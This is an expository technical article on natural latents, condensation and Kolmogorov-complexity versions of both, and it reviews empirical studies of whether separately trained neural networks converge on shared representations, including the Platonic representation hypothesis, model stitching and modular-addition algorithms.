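Many properties of a whole can't be inferred from any single part. If X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, neither alone gives any information about whether they are equal, so "equal" can't be a natural latent for them. A single atom doesn't show whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Larger parts help in this case, because the face, the fur, the bark and the genome each identify a dog. But a part of a precisely built machine may be compatible with several states of the whole, however large the part is.

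One could require only that most random samples of about 2 percent of the atoms identify the dog. This condition is too weak by itself, though it seems closer to how people recognize things. Combinations like XOR can spread information over many variables so that every such sample reveals it but no single variable does. Limiting how much information each variable can hold might exclude these cases, but that still needs a proof.

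Other categories depend on what people want. Nothing in a plant's biology makes it a weed, so a learner who studies only plants might never form the concept. If the data also include gardeners, herbicide labels and seed catalogues, the category appears in all of them, and an outsider could learn it from any large enough sample. The same goes for laws, which people can change but an observer can't change by looking at the data differently. Including people in the data works for concepts that their behaviour reveals, but it works less well for "good", because if people rate only what they can see, the latent variable behind their ratings may be "looks good".

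Another worry is that the conditions rarely hold. The exact conditions require some combinations of values to be impossible, except in the trivial case where the observables are independent. Defenders can answer that the theorem tolerates errors and that some physical systems come close to meeting the conditions, such as the gas, or any process that preserves one quantity for a long time while scrambling the rest. Wentworth and Lorell argue for these cases informally and don't calculate the errors. Anyone applying the theorem to everyday concepts such as trees or windows would first have to estimate the errors.

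The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who shares the hope behind this work, reviewed Wentworth's earlier results. His main objection, among several, was that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables and so did not cover windows, of which there are finitely many. An earlier post, *Natural Latents*, answers this with theorems that allow approximation and work for as few as two variables.

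Soares also objected that the mathematics assumed a small summary of the relevant information exists, when the hard part was to explain why such summaries exist so often. The 2025 theorem leaves this objection mostly unanswered. It shows what follows if a natural latent exists, and it characterizes the exact cases, but it doesn't explain why systems like forests or cities should have one.

He also expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of abstractions, and that a mind's design and goals would determine which ones it used. Almost any group of dogs, such as grey dogs with three legs, has general properties of its own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will favour natural latents because they are the smallest mediators, and that learners that can't rely on any single input will favour them because they are the largest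 redundant variables. They offer this as an intuition, and it doesn't cover which pairs of observables a learner will model.

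## Combining these conditions with shortest descriptions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that one natural latent is a function of the other, but the function may be too long to write down. They also have a version for individual strings, in which a short program computes one latent from the other. This version needs no probability distribution, but it states both conditions in terms of program length, so it again depends on the reference machine.

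### A customer and a bartender

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* introduces this version with a story. A customer in a foreign country sees people drinking something unfamiliar, points at a glass and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a picture on the menu, the customer says yes, and the drink the customer expected arrives. Both are Solomonoff inductors, meaning they use Solomonoff's predictor. They have exchanged only two examples, which fit many ways of sorting drinks. If the customer sorted by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer could want a blue drink and get a pink one.

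Let the strings x1, ..., xn describe individual drinks of one kind that both learners have observed. Each learner looks for a summary Λ of what the drinks have in common and strings φ1, ..., φn for each drink's remaining details. The reference machine must output x_i when it reads Λ and φ_i.

Mediation now means that the combined length of Λ and all the φ strings is within ε bits of the length of the shortest description of all the drinks together. Redundancy means that, for each drink, the combined length of Λ and some φ_i is within ε' bits of the length of the shortest description of that drink alone.

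A summary that contains the whole data set satisfies mediation, since each φ_i only has to specify which drink to print, but it fails redundancy because the shortest description of one drink doesn't include the others. An empty summary satisfies redundancy but fails mediation if the drinks have much in common, because every φ_i repeats the common part. If each string consists of the same million random bits followed by a million bits of its own noise, the shared million bits satisfy both conditions.

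### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ' satisfies redundancy to within ε' bits. Writing x for all the strings together, the theorem states that

K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε' + log K(x))

where O(...) means at most a fixed multiple of what is in the brackets. If both summaries satisfy both conditions, a short program computes either one from the other, which is structural agreement. An encrypted copy of Λ with a long random key doesn't qualify as a second natural latent, because no short program can compute it from a single drink.

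Two strings are enough to see how the proof works. The shortest total in the mediation condition is close to K(x1, x2), because the summary could contain the whole data set. It follows that x1 and x2 share almost no information once we know Λ:

K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) − K(x1, x2|Λ) ≤ ε + logarithmic terms

Next, Λ' is part of a nearly shortest program for x1. To recover such a program from its output, we can state its length and its place in the order in which programs of that length halt after printing x1. Few programs are this short, so the place takes few bits. This gives K(Λ'|x1) ≤ ε' plus logarithmic terms, and the same holds for x2. So x1 and x2 each reveal Λ', but share almost nothing beyond Λ, and Λ must therefore nearly determine Λ':

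K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε + 2ε' + logarithmic terms

This is the inequality from the probabilistic proof, with program lengths in place of entropies. The logarithmic terms account for bookkeeping, such as recording where one string ends and the next begins. For data with a complexity of a billion bits, log2 of the complexity is about 30, so ten such terms add only about 300 bits.

The translation program is short, but it can be too slow to use. To recover a million-bit program from its output, the method in the proof may have to run every program of that length. So the theorem shows that the two summaries contain nearly the same information, but it doesn't give the bartender a practical way to translate between them.

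Some work on causation also uses shared program length in place of statistical dependence. Researchers usually infer causes from dependences between variables over many cases. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) extends this to single objects. If a causal diagram treats two objects as independent given certain causes, they must share no algorithmic information given those causes, so that knowing one object doesn't help shorten the description of the other. Mediation imposes this condition on a diagram with an arrow from Λ to each string. But Λ need not be a cause, since a record of the whole data set also mediates.

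### Adding the cost of a second machine

The theorem assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same machine. The post allows for two machines by adding the length of the program that simulates one on the other to the errors, but doesn't calculate the effect.

Suppose each machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the other's programs. On the bartender's machine, a short program computes his summary from any one drink. On the customer's machine, that program may need the interpreter and be 1,000 bits longer. The proof uses this step for two drinks, so the bound on K(Λ'|Λ) rises by up to 2,000 bits. If the other errors are negligible, the customer's summary might leave this much of the bartender's undetermined:

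| Length of the bartender's summary | Most that could be undetermined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0.2% |
| 10,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 20% |
| 500 bits | 500 bits | 100% |

For the 500-bit summary, the theorem guarantees nothing, because a program can always write out 500 bits in full.

A better proof would not remove this limitation. Suppose all the drinks share a 500-bit pattern that is built into the bartender's machine. His summary can be empty, because the pattern takes almost no bits to describe in his language, while the customer's summary has to contain the pattern as a concept. So the theorem can support a claim about a rich concept, such as a species with all the details of its genome, but may not help with one that takes a few hundred bits to state. For a short concept, one would have to write both summaries in both languages and look for a direct translation.

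### Several kinds of drink

If the bar serves several kinds of drink, the two also have to agree on how to group them. In the post's example of eight drinks, one natural latent covers x1, x2, x5 and x7, another covers x3 and x4, and a third covers x6 and x8. Drinks from different groups share no information. The grouping is then unique, because if we draw a line between every two drinks that share information, each connected set of drinks is a group.

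Real drinks rarely separate this cleanly. If every drink comes in a glass, all eight share information and end up in one group. The post proposes letting the machine read background knowledge. If both people already know about glasses, that information no longer connects the drinks. But each person may use only knowledge that the other can be expected to have, so the kinds they find depend on shared background knowledge as well as a shared machine.

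The post gives no worked example of strings with a natural latent. In a review published with it, a reviewer asks for one and suggests choosing a complex program Λ that always halts, feeding it long random strings, and using its outputs as the data. The reviewer expects Λ to be a natural latent with high probability but isn't certain.

The construction works if the program prints the same million bits before each random string. But if the program stores 1,000 different pages of random bits and uses part of the random string to choose one page to print, each output reveals only that page, so Λ fails the redundancy condition. The construction therefore also requires that almost all of Λ can be recovered from each output.

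### Condensation

A natural latent also requires all the strings to share whatever any two of them share. If only two of three cocktails contain gin, the three have no natural latent. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) allows different groups of observations to share different things.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the motivation for Eisenstat's approach. The shortest program for some data may be unreadable, because it is chosen only for its length. Someone who keeps a diary of the birds at a feeder may want to look up one visit without decompressing the whole diary. Eisenstat therefore asks for a description that makes many different questions easy to answer.

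Demski compares this to an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the explanation of differential equations should have its own notebook with both tags. Otherwise, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the same explanation twice.

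In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables X1, ..., Xn, called the given variables. The notebooks are latent variables Y_B, one for each group B of given variables, though many can be empty. Each X_i must be recoverable from the latents whose groups include it. For a set of questions A, the conditioned score is

score(A) = sum of H(Y_B | latents above Y_B), over every group B that overlaps A

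The latents above Y_B are those whose groups contain all of B and more. The clerk always fetches them along with Y_B, so they can help shorten Y_B. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every A.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". There are four bits in all, one for the topic and one to choose each word. The table shows the scores of four ways to store them:

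| Words asked about | Minimum | Everything in one notebook | Each word separately | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ordinary compression depends only on the last row, where a single notebook does as well as a separate one for the topic. In the other rows, a separate notebook does better.

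### When two condensations agree

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) sets out Eisenstat's agreement theorem. If two people have perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for every group B, each person's Y_B and the latents above it together determine the other's.

The two people's individual latents needn't match. One person's notebook for word 1 might record whether it is the first or second word of its topic, while the other's might record the same bit, but flipped whenever the topic is tools. Neither bit alone determines the other, but once we know the topic, we can work out either bit from the other.

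Perfect condensation is a strict condition because every given variable in a group must determine that group's latent on its own. For imperfect condensations, a more general theorem compares one person's latents with a somewhat larger collection of the other's. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by how far the required independences fail.

We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting the latent in the notebook with all the tags and each observable in its own notebook. This at most doubles the error. Conversely, for any set of observables in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weaker kind of natural latent. It can be recovered from the observables even when any one of them is left out, but not necessarily from each observable alone.

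Some data have no good condensation. Let X1 and X2 be fair coin tosses and let X3 record whether they differ. Each variable has 1 bit of entropy, any two have 2 bits, and so do all three. In a perfect condensation, the notebook for all three would have to contain

1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1 bit

which is impossible. The same sum shows that in any arrangement, at least one set of questions takes at least a quarter of a bit more than the minimum.

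*Research directions in condensation* relaxes the requirement on single variables, so that a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough part of its group. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together can reveal the biases. Two condensations that meet this relaxed requirement should match latent for latent if their groups differ enough. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one should determine each latent in the other. The post describes these results informally, without theorems or proofs, and calls for less artificial examples. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that a low conditioned score gives bounds on the relaxed conditions, which connects them to the original theory.

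### Condensation with programs

The theory so far requires a probability distribution. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches a version for individual data. A top program prints a set of observations, each labelled with its location, and can look things up in a list of other strings. To score a subset of the observations, we delete as many of the listed strings as we can while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what remains.

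For an image of two red squares, the list might contain a string for "red square" and one for each particular square. Printing a single pixel of a square takes the top program and two of these strings, which together are far longer than the pixel's shortest description. Printing the whole square takes the same three pieces, which together are close in length to the square's shortest description.

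The choice of language affects every score, because every question requires the top program. If a different machine makes that program 1,000 bits longer, the extra length hardly matters for a large, detailed image but can outweigh everything else for a single pixel.

The sketch also handles very small pieces poorly, because each string in the list takes at least one bit. A random sequence of 1,000 bits, 70 percent of them 1s, compresses to about 881 bits, but storing each bit separately takes at least 1,000. Grouping the bits saves space, but answering a question about one bit then requires retrieving its whole group. The post describes a possible repair, perhaps unfinished, that it attributes to Eisenstat. The top program would assign probabilities to the other strings, so a 1 would take about 0.5 bits and a 0 about 1.7.

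### What each approach takes as given

| Approach | What the learners must share | What agrees | Is the translation short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents with probabilities | A distribution and a division into observables | One latent | Not necessarily |
| Natural latents for strings | The strings, background knowledge, and a machine or a short interpreter | One summary per group | Yes, but it may be very slow |
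| Condensation with probabilities | A distribution and a list of given variables | Each latent together with those above it | Not necessarily |

Demski prefers to think of the given variables as questions that interest someone. The choice of questions can then remove structure as well as reveal it. If someone always treats the three words as a single question, one notebook is perfect and there is no reason to store the topic separately.

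*Elementary condensation* ran into this problem with language models. It took features from a model's activations and tagged each with the word positions correlated with it. On the opening words of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder improved the score. On random windows of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. The post attributes this to positions such as "third word" having little in common across random windows, and says that using phrases as the given variables might work better.

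Demski also finds the rules of the information desk artificial. Several questions asked at once could count as one complex question. If only retrieval had to be minimized, the best solution would then be to compress the answer to each complex question separately, with no shared notebooks. Minimizing storage as well as retrieval might bring back shared notebooks, but Eisenstat's agreement theorem doesn't cover that case.

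## Testing whether different learners found the same concepts

Natural latents and condensation describe conditions under which two learners must agree. Anyone who has two trained networks can also look inside both and check. The claim they want to check usually rests on this argument:

1. Both learners compress the same data well.
2. Good compressions of the same data contain the same structure.
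3. So both learners have found the same concepts.

The second step needs a shared description language. Without one, it fails even for the 16-bit string, whose best model differed between two languages. The theorem on natural latents can replace this step only where the data have a natural latent and both learners use it. Otherwise, we have to measure how far the learners agree.

### Agreement as a short translation

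Let A be the set of concepts inside one learner and B the set inside the other. The two sets match if K(A|B), the length of the shortest translation from B to A, is much smaller than K(A), and K(B|A) is much smaller than K(B). Both conditions are needed because B might contain all of A along with much that the first learner never found.

Every working translation gives an upper limit on K(A|B). If the translation makes mistakes, the limit has to include the bits that correct them:

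K(A|B) ≤ bits for the rule + bits for the corrections + constant

A low limit is evidence of agreement, but a high one is inconclusive because there may be a shorter, undiscovered translation. One should also compare the translation's length with that of the best compression of A that doesn't use B. If A is a regular grid of directions, for example, it has a short description without B, so a short translation isn't evidence that A and B agree.

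A feature dictionary with 24,576 directions in a layer of 768 activations takes 151 million bits to write out at 8 bits per number. If a second dictionary contains the same directions in another order, stating the order takes about 323,000 bits. If it is a rotated copy, the rotation has 294,528 free numbers and takes about 2.4 million bits. Both figures are under 2 percent of the dictionary's length, so a constant difference of a few thousand bits between two description languages would hardly matter. But ten of those directions take only 61,440 bits to write out, about a fortieth as many as the rotation, so a rotation is evidence of agreement only if it matches many concepts at once.

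### Measures that people can compute

Researchers rarely count these bits. They use quicker measures, each of which ignores certain differences between networks:

| Measure | What one does | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Fit a matrix that turns one network's activations into the other's | Any reversible linear mixing, or only rotations if one restricts the matrix |
| Stitching | Join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and measure accuracy | Anything the task doesn't need |
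| Neighbour overlap | List each input's k most similar inputs in both networks and count the shared ones | All distances, as long as the lists stay the same |
| Kernel alignment (CKA) | Tabulate the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network and compare the tables | Rotation and overall scale |

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that networks said to share a representation share it up to some transformation, and that methods differ in which transformations they allow. The allowed transformations are a description language for translations between representations. The measures are also related, as *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows by using kernel alignment to bound the error of a stitched network.

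A flexible enough map between two learners' representations can make them appear to agree even when they share no concepts. Suppose we fit a linear map on 1,024 inputs, using a layer with at least 1,024 units. Unless the activation vectors for those inputs are linearly dependent, some matrix maps them exactly to any target, even random numbers. We therefore have to test the map on new inputs to tell whether it reflects a real correspondence.

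Testing stitched networks on new inputs may not be enough to show that they found the same concepts. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained for different tasks, on different kinds of data, into networks trained on images. They could even replace the first network with clustered random noise. With handwritten digits, for example, the noise might form ten clusters, one for each digit, and the stitching layer would only have to move each cluster to where the second network expects that digit. High accuracy would then show only that both sides separate ten classes, not how either represents a digit.

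Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small image network often worked when stitched into much earlier layers of another, though one wouldn't expect those layers to contain the same information. They suspect that the stitching layer finds an input unlike the second network's usual one that still produces the right answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that stitched networks can also use cues that neither original network had learned. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines one remedy, training the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's own activations instead of rewarding correct answers.

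### Separating the data from the architecture

Even a genuine short translation doesn't show where the agreement came from. Two networks may agree because of the data, or because they share an architecture and so a description language. To separate these causes, one can train networks in four combinations:

| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | Only the random seed differs | Tests the effect of the language |
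| **Different data** | Tests the effect of the data | Tests whether agreement survives both changes |

Suppose two networks that differ only in their random seed have an agreement score of 0.8, where chance gives 0. If changing the architecture lowers the score to 0.3 and changing the data lowers it only to 0.75, most of the agreement depends on the architecture. If the two figures are swapped, most of it depends on the data.

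Training networks on different data can mean using different samples of the same subject or different subjects altogether. Networks trained on separate collections of street photographs should still agree if they learned something about streets. If a network trained on street photographs agrees just as well with one trained on chest X-rays, their shared concepts are either very general or a product of the architecture.

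The comparison needs a chance baseline, made by shuffling one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's. Untrained networks provide a second baseline. The comparison also needs several seeds in each cell, because a difference between architectures means little if it is no larger than the difference between seeds. A full design would also vary the training method, because Kumar and colleagues' bred and trained networks drew the same pictures with very different internals.

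### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging to one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models in which items they placed close together.

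The agreement was far from complete. The highest overlap between two models was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With ten neighbours per item, that is about 1.6 shared neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks have a bias toward simple solutions that grows with size. The third reason is a form of the compression argument, and it holds only if the same things are simple for different architectures.

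Their mathematical argument makes a similar assumption explicit. It covers learners trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For the best such learner, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, this comes to 2 bits. If pictures and sentences both record every event without loss, the probabilities are the same for both, so the learners end up with the same table of similarities. The proof is sound for that idealized world. But it gives every learner the same objective and the same way of expressing similarity, so it assumes the shared language that the general argument needs.

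### Corrections for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they learned. First, the expected CKA score for unrelated representations of width d on n inputs grows roughly as d/n, and this ratio reached 8 in their 204 vision–language pairs. Second, researchers tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, so their best score is likely to be higher by chance than that of two shallow networks.

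Gröger and colleagues' correction shuffles the correspondence between pictures and captions, applies the same shuffle to every layer, and again takes the best match. Repeating this gives a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. A raw score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.17.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on distances or overall layout.

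You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changed both the scale and whether distances count at the same time. As a large-scale measure without distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Agreement about these links also survived the correction and generally rose with capability. However, the new measure partly overlaps with the old one, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree.

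They also weighted each shared link by how closely the two networks agreed on its length:

exp(−|log D1 − log D2| / τ)

Here D1 and D2 are the rescaled distances and τ sets the tolerance. The trend with capability flattened as τ decreased. But τ = 0.01, described as a moderate setting, is severe, because two distances that differ by 10 percent get a weight of less than 0.0001. Even networks that differ only in their seeds might lose most of their score under this rule, so the seed comparison is needed to interpret the drop.

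### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the same queries but searched among many more items:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
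| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The lower scores are still far above chance. Pairs of language models, or of vision models, still matched much more closely in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a fault of the measure. Vision and language models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a dense collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of a fixed number, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew.

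Captions leave out visual detail, which could explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer captions, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two vision models, as measured by CKA. It was only 51 to 58 percent on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances.

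They also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't follow the earlier trend. Using the newer models' average agreement as the prediction for each one would have been more accurate than extending the old trend line. On two of the original measures of language ability, the trend partly continued. They held the vision side fixed, so they haven't ruled out further convergence if both sides improve.

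Better measurements wouldn't settle what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older problem from philosophy. If a unit responds to dogs and also, in bad light, to foxes, it might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or badly lit fox" and always be right. Two networks with this same unit would correlate perfectly on it, but the correlation couldn't show which of these the unit represents.

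### Changing one thing at a time

Image and text models differ in so many ways that their partial agreement is hard to explain. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, come closer to a controlled test of architecture. They compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Both models had trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues built feature dictionaries for every layer and found, for each Pythia feature, the feature elsewhere whose activity was most strongly correlated with it:

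| Compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Another dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba, so the agreement appears only when one chooses to describe the activations with sparse features.

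Two details weaken the result. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the single-token concepts were partly built into the input.

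*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also compared the two architectures and placed 99.98 percent of Mamba's features towards the top of an overlap scale. Nagaraj calls this preliminary support for universal features. The percentage is surprisingly high, given how many features can change when only an autoencoder's random seed changes. When nearly every feature scores well on a measure, interpreting the scores requires a shuffled baseline.

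Different architectures can learn more similar representations when they are trained on more data. *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) compares a network that has a separate slot for each object with one that mixes all objects together. As training data increased, the distances between scenes in one network became more similar to those in the other, reaching a correlation of about 0.8. Both networks learned by contrasting observations, and the paper concludes that data produce alignment only with a suitable training objective.

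The effect of the data is easier to see. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) tried to align versions of CLIP with a single rotation or reflection. This worked better between two versions with different architectures but probably the same training data than between versions trained on different data. But the two architectures were closely related, so the description language changed only slightly.

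Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the data more carefully. They trained pairs of networks whose training sets shared anywhere from none to all of their examples, using ten seeds for images and six for text. CKA generally rose with the overlap. In another experiment, they trained both networks on the same images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels, so that one network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. CKA rose as the labels became more alike, so the structure a network learns depends on its prediction task even when the images are identical. They did not vary the architecture, which leaves half of the two-by-two table empty.

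Networks trained on different tasks can still learn similar representations. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) held data and architecture fixed and trained networks to estimate different spatial properties. In early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task but with different seeds, though their late layers did differ across tasks.

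Untrained networks help to rule out the explanation that architecture alone makes models align. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models align 30 to 100 times more than untrained ones, and concludes that learning causes the alignment and the architecture doesn't. The conclusion about architecture goes too far, because an architecture may still determine which patterns training finds. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) also found a weak trace of the trained structure in untrained networks.

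### Translating between embeddings without examples

A text encoder turns a document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between encoders without ever showing it the same document in both forms. It had to match the overall shapes of the two sets of embeddings. They then translated embeddings from one encoder into the spaces of two others, GTR and GTE, and checked how often the nearest true embedding belonged to the right document:

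| Target | Method | Average similarity to the true embedding | Right document nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | Jha and colleagues' translator | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTE | Jha and colleagues' translator | 0.87 | 95% |
| GTE | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% |

The baseline, optimal transport, matches two clouds of points while moving them as little as possible. For GTE, its average similarity was almost as high as the translator's, but it almost never identified the right document. Average similarity alone would not have shown that the translator succeeded where the baseline failed.

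This is some of the best evidence that separately trained models share structure. The translator was trained without matching pairs, so it couldn't memorize them. But all the models were text encoders, so the result doesn't show that a learner with other data or senses would have the same geometry. The translator's length also matters. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose, which makes the length easy to count. A 768 × 768 matrix is short compared with a million translated embeddings, but not compared with a few hundred.

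### Different algorithms for the same sum

Researchers can study small networks trained on arithmetic more closely, because they can work out the whole algorithm. One such task is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks learn at least two ways of doing this kind of addition.

Both algorithms first place each number on a circle, so that 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies at 210 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 420 again.

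The midpoint causes a problem when the numbers are opposite each other. For 8 + 2, it is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. Networks get round this by using several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score of a possible answer c on one circle as

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

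where k sets the speed. The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the two algorithms as they varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions. The task stayed the same, so changing the architecture changed the structure that a network found. Some networks also ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

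*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one algorithm. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Pizza units look almost identical to simpler ones once the inputs are suitably relabelled.

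Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't use translation length to choose between them. Multiplying a Clock score by one factor gives a Pizza score, so the translation is very short. But each algorithm takes only a few lines to write out, so no translation can be much shorter than the algorithm. As with the 500-bit drink, the test is not very informative for concepts this small.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the question to groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine, such as the rotations of a cube. Networks of different architectures consistently learned one family of algorithms, but the members a particular network used, and the order in which they developed, were arbitrary. For addition on a 59-hour clock, the choice of members would correspond to the speeds of the circles. There are 29 distinct speeds, so specifying four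 of them takes about 15 bits. A researcher who knows the family knows what to look for in a new network, but still has to examine that network to find out which members it uses.

### Comparisons with human concepts

Huh and colleagues compared how people perceive colours with how often colours occur together in photographs and in text. All three gave roughly the same layout, with similar colours close together. The photographs and text match a human concept, but they aren't independent of human perception, because people wrote the text and took the photographs with cameras built to suit human eyes.

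Researchers can show people pictures of three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests the effect of adjusting each network's features to reproduce these choices. Before the adjustment, the correlations between different networks' distances for 1,854 object images were typically between 0.2 and 0.5. Afterwards, the networks looked much more alike. Because the adjustment is fitted to human answers, a good match with people afterwards is weak evidence that the network already had human concepts. A stronger test would fit the adjustment on some objects, compare its predictions for kinds of object not used in the fitting with people's choices, and run the same procedure on an untrained network.
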